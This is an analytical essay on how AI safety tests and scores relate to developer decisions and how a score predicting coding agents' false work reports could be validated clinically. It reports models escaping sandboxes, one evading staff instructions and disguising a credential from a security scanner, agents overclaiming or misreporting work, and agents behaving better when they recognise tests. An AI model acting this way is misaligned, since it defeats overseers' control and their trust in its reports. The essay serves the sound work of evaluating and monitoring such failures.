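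AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. In Wessler and colleagues' terms, these tasks are closely related to those developers use to score their models, while laboratory work is distantly related. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

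The laboratory trial covers only mid-2025 models and how beginners used them at the time, so it provides little evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst that advanced AI could do.

### What prompted five decisions

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in that trial. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, intended mainly to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had promised these safeguards for any model that crossed a certain capability threshold. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The decision therefore depended both on tests and on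 a judgement about what to do when tests are inconclusive.

The laboratory trial does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Its results are compatible with AI more than doubling beginners' chances of success, and participants could choose among several companies' models. A developer that acts before it is certain accepts some false alarms, as a doctor does when admitting patients with a 2% risk.

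The table compares that decision with four from 2026.

| Decision | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | The model might have crossed a threshold |
| OpenAI suspends staff access to a long-running model | By July 2026 | Misbehaviour in internal use |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training | August 2026 | A model escaped its sandbox |
| OpenAI pauses training again | September 2026 | A model escaped a restricted training environment |
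| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 | Wish for better security and alignment |

Incidents prompted all three of OpenAI's decisions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment, according to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

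During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That documentation would presumably include test results. If OpenAI follows the proposal, scores could regularly inform decisions that have so far followed incidents.

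Anthropic seems to have delayed training out of general caution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slowing AI development that autumn and announced the delay in a further essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. The delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". Anthropic must have assessed its models and security in some way to decide that they fell short, but Amodei mentions no score or threshold in this explanation.

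People who agreed on the evidence could still disagree about what to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe and partly about what China would do, and no benchmark measures either.

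### Tests built from failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a decision and a set of tests affected each other. It describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When staff began using the model, it misbehaved in some ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on required it to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published them on GitHub. In another case, it disguised an access credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

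OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole tasks instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

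OpenAI also says that improving the model's results on the new tests made it safer in use. Few benchmarks have such evidence. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the model's training, the monitoring and the tests at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed. The replay has the same weakness as testing a clinical score on the patients used to develop it, because OpenAI was trying to fix failures on those tasks.

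Tests of this kind can also make a model look improved when it is not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of its attempts at each of many tasks. If its developer reruns the same model on only the tasks where it misbehaved, it will misbehave on about 20% of them, an apparent fall from 100%. A fair comparison would run the old and new models on those tasks the same number of times. Even then, the result would not show how often the new model misbehaves in ordinary work, because the developer chose tasks on which the old model had misbehaved.

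Tests built from past failures, such as OpenAI's older *Challenging Prompts*, help check that a known problem has not returned, but they may miss new ones. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it also wants limited releases, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

### What would have happened without the score

None of these cases shows that a score changed a decision, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a company tests ten models and adds safeguards to the two that cross its threshold. The public record would look the same whether the scores prompted those safeguards or managers already worried about the two models would have added them anyway.

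In the Dutch trial of HEART, researchers could compare decisions at the same hospitals with and without the score, and count how often doctors overrode it. AI developers make release decisions far less often than doctors make decisions about patients, and each concerns a different model in different commercial and political circumstances. The same company also usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides what to do, so managers who want to release a model can influence the threshold and the tests as well as the final decision.

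The five known cases are also unrepresentative, because a pause or a new safeguard makes the news but a routine release does not, even if a reassuring score persuaded the company to go ahead. Scores may therefore affect many more decisions than these cases suggest, including decisions to release a model that later causes harm.

It is even harder to establish whether a decision made anyone safer. If nobody ever builds a weapon with the help of Claude Opus 4, that could be because the safeguards stopped someone or because there was nobody to stop.

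## How a clinical-style validation of an AI score would be run, and where it breaks down

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does programming and office work for software firms, and now wants to offer it to retailers and hospitals. The agent sometimes reports that it has finished work when it has not. The company has built a score that predicts how often this will happen, and could test it much as researchers tested HEART. The method suits a failure this common, but works less well for rarer, more serious ones.

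### Stating what the score predicts

The company first decides what it will use the score for. It wants to choose which tasks a person should check before the customer sees the agent's report, so the score can use only facts known before the agent starts, such as how many files the agent must read and whether a program can test the result. The score is the predicted chance of a false report, and its average over a customer's tasks is that customer's predicted rate of false reports. The company decides to test these predictions over each customer's first 30 days.

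The validation then has to define a false report, and published rates vary with the definition. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real use, and 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review sets of files. In 36% of 1,140 runs, the agent claimed a complete review even though it had seen no part of at least one file. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service requests, and in about 6% of them the agent claimed to have done something it had not. The 10.3% figure in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is a share of the failures users described, so it does not measure how often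 agents misreport their work.

The company defines a false report broadly, as one that claims a result the agent's log contradicts. A narrower definition could miss serious cases. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done. The tests had passed, but the user did not have the work.

### Freezing the score and choosing where to test it

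Before testing, the company fixes the formula, the risk threshold that triggers a check and the instructions for judging reports. It also specifies exactly which system the score describes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

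These details can change results. When Smyth and colleagues required three Claude models to delegate work to helper agents, the models covered all the files more often, but when they missed some, they were more likely to mislead the user about it. An update that changed how often an agent delegates could therefore make the score inaccurate even if the model stayed the same.

The company then tests the frozen score on customers increasingly unlike those it used to build the score. It might begin with new software firms, move on to programmers at a retailer, and finish with hospital clerks who use other tools and another language.

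Advani's study shows why a range of settings matters. It tested a simple statistical program that estimates from the agent's closing message whether a claim of success is false. The last column uses Wessler and colleagues' scale, which measures the change in the part of the AUC above 0.5.

| Data used for testing | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the same data | 0.940 | |
| Models not used in training | 0.913 | −6% |
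| Tasks not used in training | 0.825 | −26% |
| Another industry (airline to retail or the reverse) | 0.665 | −63% |

The program evaluates reports after the agent has written them, so a score calculated beforehand could lose more or less than this. But the loss between industries is far larger than the typical 17% loss for clinical scores in distantly related populations.

### A result in English that did not hold in Hausa

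Changing only the language of the questions can have a large effect. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five were small models that run offline on ordinary computers, and the sixth was a frontier model. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

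The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One produced no output for most of the Hausa questions, and another answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili. Others gave fluent but wrong advice, which is more dangerous because a patient might follow it. Two of the small models had extra medical training, but it did not help them in Hausa.

The study has only 128 responses, and the raters had no clinical qualifications. They often disagreed about which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.22), mainly because they treated unintelligible replies to emergencies differently. Either 38% or 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how one counts those replies. The fall in correctness is better supported, since the second rater, working independently, gave the small models an average correctness score of only 0.18 in Hausa.

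The paper attributes the low Hausa scores to the small models rather than the language, because the frontier model's average fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa. That comparison is very weak, because some requests to the frontier model failed and, judging by the published averages, the raters scored only eight of its answers, all about tuberculosis. On the same questions, the small models averaged about 1.6 in English and 0.05 in Hausa, so the frontier model seems to have done better. But four questions in each language are little evidence of how it would handle malaria, let alone how other frontier models would.

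### Counting the events

The precision of a validation depends mainly on how many events it includes. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew thousands of samples of different sizes from the records of about two million British patients and tested six models on each sample. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. They also cite a published validation that had only one event and reported a perfect c statistic of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

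Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each model and setting. They calculated that validating a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate would need 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. About 149 such events would have been enough to estimate the c statistic, but estimating the calibration slope required many more.

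The number of tasks required is the number of events divided by the rate.

| False reports per 100,000 tasks | Tasks needed for 100 events | Tasks needed for 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The company expects a false report in about 10% of tasks, so it plans for 2,000 tasks. Many of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT are far rarer. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, it would take about a million conversations to observe 100 events. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 8 to 12 per 100,000.

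Williams and colleagues suggest reducing the work by *stratified sampling*, which means reviewing a larger share of the conversations where failures are most likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations are long, complicated tasks, and these contain 80 of the 100 events. Reviewers could read all 10,000 and a random tenth of the rest, counting each event in that tenth ten times. They would read 109,000 conversations instead of a million, but the confidence interval would widen to about 7 to 13 per 100,000. They would also need to know in advance where most failures were likely to be.

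The 2,000 tasks should come from many customers, because the score's accuracy may vary between them.

### Measuring, recalibrating and retesting

Suppose the company runs the score silently on 2,000 tasks from 20 new customers and gets these results.

| Band | Tasks | Predicted rate | False reports | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 2% | 39 | 4% |
| Middle | 600 | 10% | 109 | 18% |
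| High | 400 | 30% | 185 | 46% |
| All | 2,000 | 10% | 333 | 17% |

The c statistic is 0.79, so the score ranks tasks fairly well. But it predicted 200 false reports and there were 333. The odds of a false report are about twice the predicted odds in every band, so a new intercept would be enough to recalibrate the score.

That correction changes which tasks the company checks, because it has decided to check any task with a predicted risk of at least 15%. Using that threshold means accepting nearly six unnecessary checks for each false report caught. With the original predictions, staff would check only the high band and catch 185 of the 333 false reports. After the correction, they would also check the middle band and catch 294, raising the net benefit from 0.074 to 0.085. Checking every task would give a net benefit of 0.019.

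The company has now used these customers' results to adjust the score, so it needs to retest the score on other customers. If the score ranks tasks badly in a new industry, the company may have to retrain it. In Advani's study, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new industry raised the AUC of one simple detector from about 0.70 to between 0.79 and 0.83.

### Testing whether the score helps customers

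An accurate score could still be useless if staff ignore it or their checks miss the problem. The company can test for this with a stepped-wedge trial. If it has 20 customers, it might switch four randomly chosen customers to score-guided checks every two weeks until all 20 have switched.

Before the switch, customers should get as many checks as they will get after it, but on randomly chosen tasks. Otherwise the trial would show only that more checking catches more errors. In the invented example, checking 1,000 of the 2,000 tasks at random would catch about 167 false reports, and checking the 1,000 riskiest would catch 294. The trial would measure how much of that difference remains in practice.

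The main outcome would be the number of false reports that reach customers unnoticed. Auditors could count them by reading a random sample of logs without knowing whether each customer had switched. Complaints alone would miss the reports that customers wrongly believed. The company could also measure lost time. In Yang and colleagues' study, users who challenged a false claim needed an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with it, and the agent spent about 13 minutes on the extra work (the median was under six minutes).

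Simulated customers cannot replace this trial. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation before real customers use them. Tools that would change an account return invented responses, so the simulation cannot show whether a refund would go through, which is the most important thing to find out about an agent that might falsely claim to have paid one. Nubank uses the simulation to weed out bad versions but still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

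After the trial, the company would keep checking a random sample of tasks and repeat the validation whenever it changed the model, tools or instructions. If 17% of tasks produced an event, checking about 600 tasks a month would provide about 100 events a month.

### How AI systems differ from patients

HEART's validations included thousands of separate patients. There are far fewer AI models, and many are closely related. Smyth and colleagues' 12 models came from only seven developers. If the company compared 12 models' test scores with their rates in real use and found a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, even if the models were independent. The best response is to treat each task as a patient, as the example does. The company can then learn a lot about one agent with many customers, but not whether the same score would work for a different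 agent.

AI models are also replaced quickly. The Dutch HEART trial recruited patients for more than a year, whereas Williams and colleagues' data cover four successive ChatGPT models in about eight months. A company with many users can gather data much faster than a hospital, so it may finish a validation before the next model arrives. It can also validate its procedure for building scores instead of any single score. Success on five models in a row would be some reason to trust the procedure on a sixth, though five is a small sample. Advani's detector lost little accuracy on unfamiliar models from the same period, but one trained on agents from 2024 had an AUC of only 0.73 on newer agents.

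An agent that recognises a test may report its work more honestly than usual, whereas a patient's arteries do not change when a doctor calculates a score. Smyth and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using realistic tasks and the software that people normally use with each model, but they also asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, which many users would not do. Validation on real tasks offers some protection, because if the agent behaves better in tests, the score will predict too few false reports, and the company will see this and can correct it. The correction will stop working if a later model is better at recognising tests.

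Safeguards are less likely to distort the results here than treatment is in medicine. In the example, staff check the work after the agent has written its report, so the company can record whether the report was false before anyone corrects it. But if the company responds to a worrying forecast by retraining the agent, it can only find out whether the forecast was right by keeping the old version running on some tasks, which nobody should want when the behaviour is dangerous.

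### When another model decides what happened

Few companies can afford to have people read thousands of logs, so another model will often label the outcomes. Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had completed a customer's request, and none had an AUC above 0.65, even when given the full requirements of the task. The judges tended to label a request as completed when the agent sounded confident.

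Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With detailed instructions about what to check in the agent's records, these figures rose to 87% and 91%. The figures are based on labels that one researcher assigned and a second checked, which is weaker than two people labelling independently.

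That accuracy is good enough when failures are common. The instructed model wrongly flagged only about 2.2% of sound claims, and about a fifth of the claims in the sample were unfaithful, so most flags were right. But if only 10 in every 100,000 claims were unfaithful, a million claims would include 100 unfaithful ones. The model would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag about 22,400 sound claims. Unless people reviewed every flag, the measured rate of unfaithful claims would be more than 200 times too high.

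A program can sometimes answer the question instead. Smyth and colleagues used the record of each agent's tool calls to determine which files it had seen, and needed a model only to interpret the agent's claims. This is more reliable, but it works only for simple claims, such as having opened a file.

### Private data and harms nobody can let accumulate

Outside researchers can test HEART at their own hospitals, but they usually cannot see a company's logs, which may contain trade secrets or medical records. Customers or an auditor could run the frozen score on their own computers and return only the totals. The validation table above needs only six totals, the number of tasks and the number of false reports in each of the three bands. Outsiders could then check the score's accuracy, although they would still need some of the logs to check the labels or find out why the score had failed.

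The hardest problem, which has no good clinical parallel, is that no developer could let 100 people carry out attacks with a model's help in order to validate a score that predicts such attacks. Researchers can count heart attacks without causing any, because heart attacks happen whether or not anyone is studying a score. The company can also count 333 false reports, because most of them do little damage.

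The best reply is to validate the score on a less serious event that tends to come first, such as an agent getting around a restriction. But this doesn't show how often that event leads to a catastrophe. Suppose agents get around restrictions 100 times in a million tasks. If one in 1,000 of these incidents leads to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 per million tasks. If it is one in a million, the expected number is 0.0001. Data on the incidents alone cannot show which rate is right, however accurately the score predicts the incidents. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may not reveal a danger that comes from a new ability. For harms of this kind, developers need other evidence, such as whether their safeguards stop skilled people who try to defeat them.

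### Whether safety is a property of the model

The validation above tests an agent with particular customers and tools, and some researchers think this is the only sensible way to assess safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies how people will use the model. In their main example, phishing, a fraudulent email may contain only a request to open a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model isn't given, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. They conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, as email scanners are.

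In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly argues that benchmark scores often fail to predict how safe a deployed system is because they don't account for who is using it and why.

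Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and say their argument is weaker for accidents and reward hacking. They think it makes sense to study models when the danger is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. A false report is closer to these exceptions than to phishing, because the agent's log often contains the evidence that the report is wrong.

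*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Scoring models also has practical benefits. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so fixing a fault in it can protect all of them, including those too small to run a validation. Developers also have to make release decisions before any customer has used the model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) favours testing under realistic conditions, but it objects mainly that current safety scores combine different qualities in one number. It recommends separate results for an agent's competence, its restraint and its resistance to manipulation.

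Advani's data suggest that the model and the deployment both matter a lot. Agents falsely claimed success in about 10% of airline and retail requests but only 0.4% of telecom requests, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The industries differed in other ways too, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap. Among the models, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success on 13% of the tasks it failed, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The company in the example could reasonably use such figures to choose a model before it had any new customers. To predict how many false reports a hospital would receive, it would need to test the agent on the hospital's own tasks.
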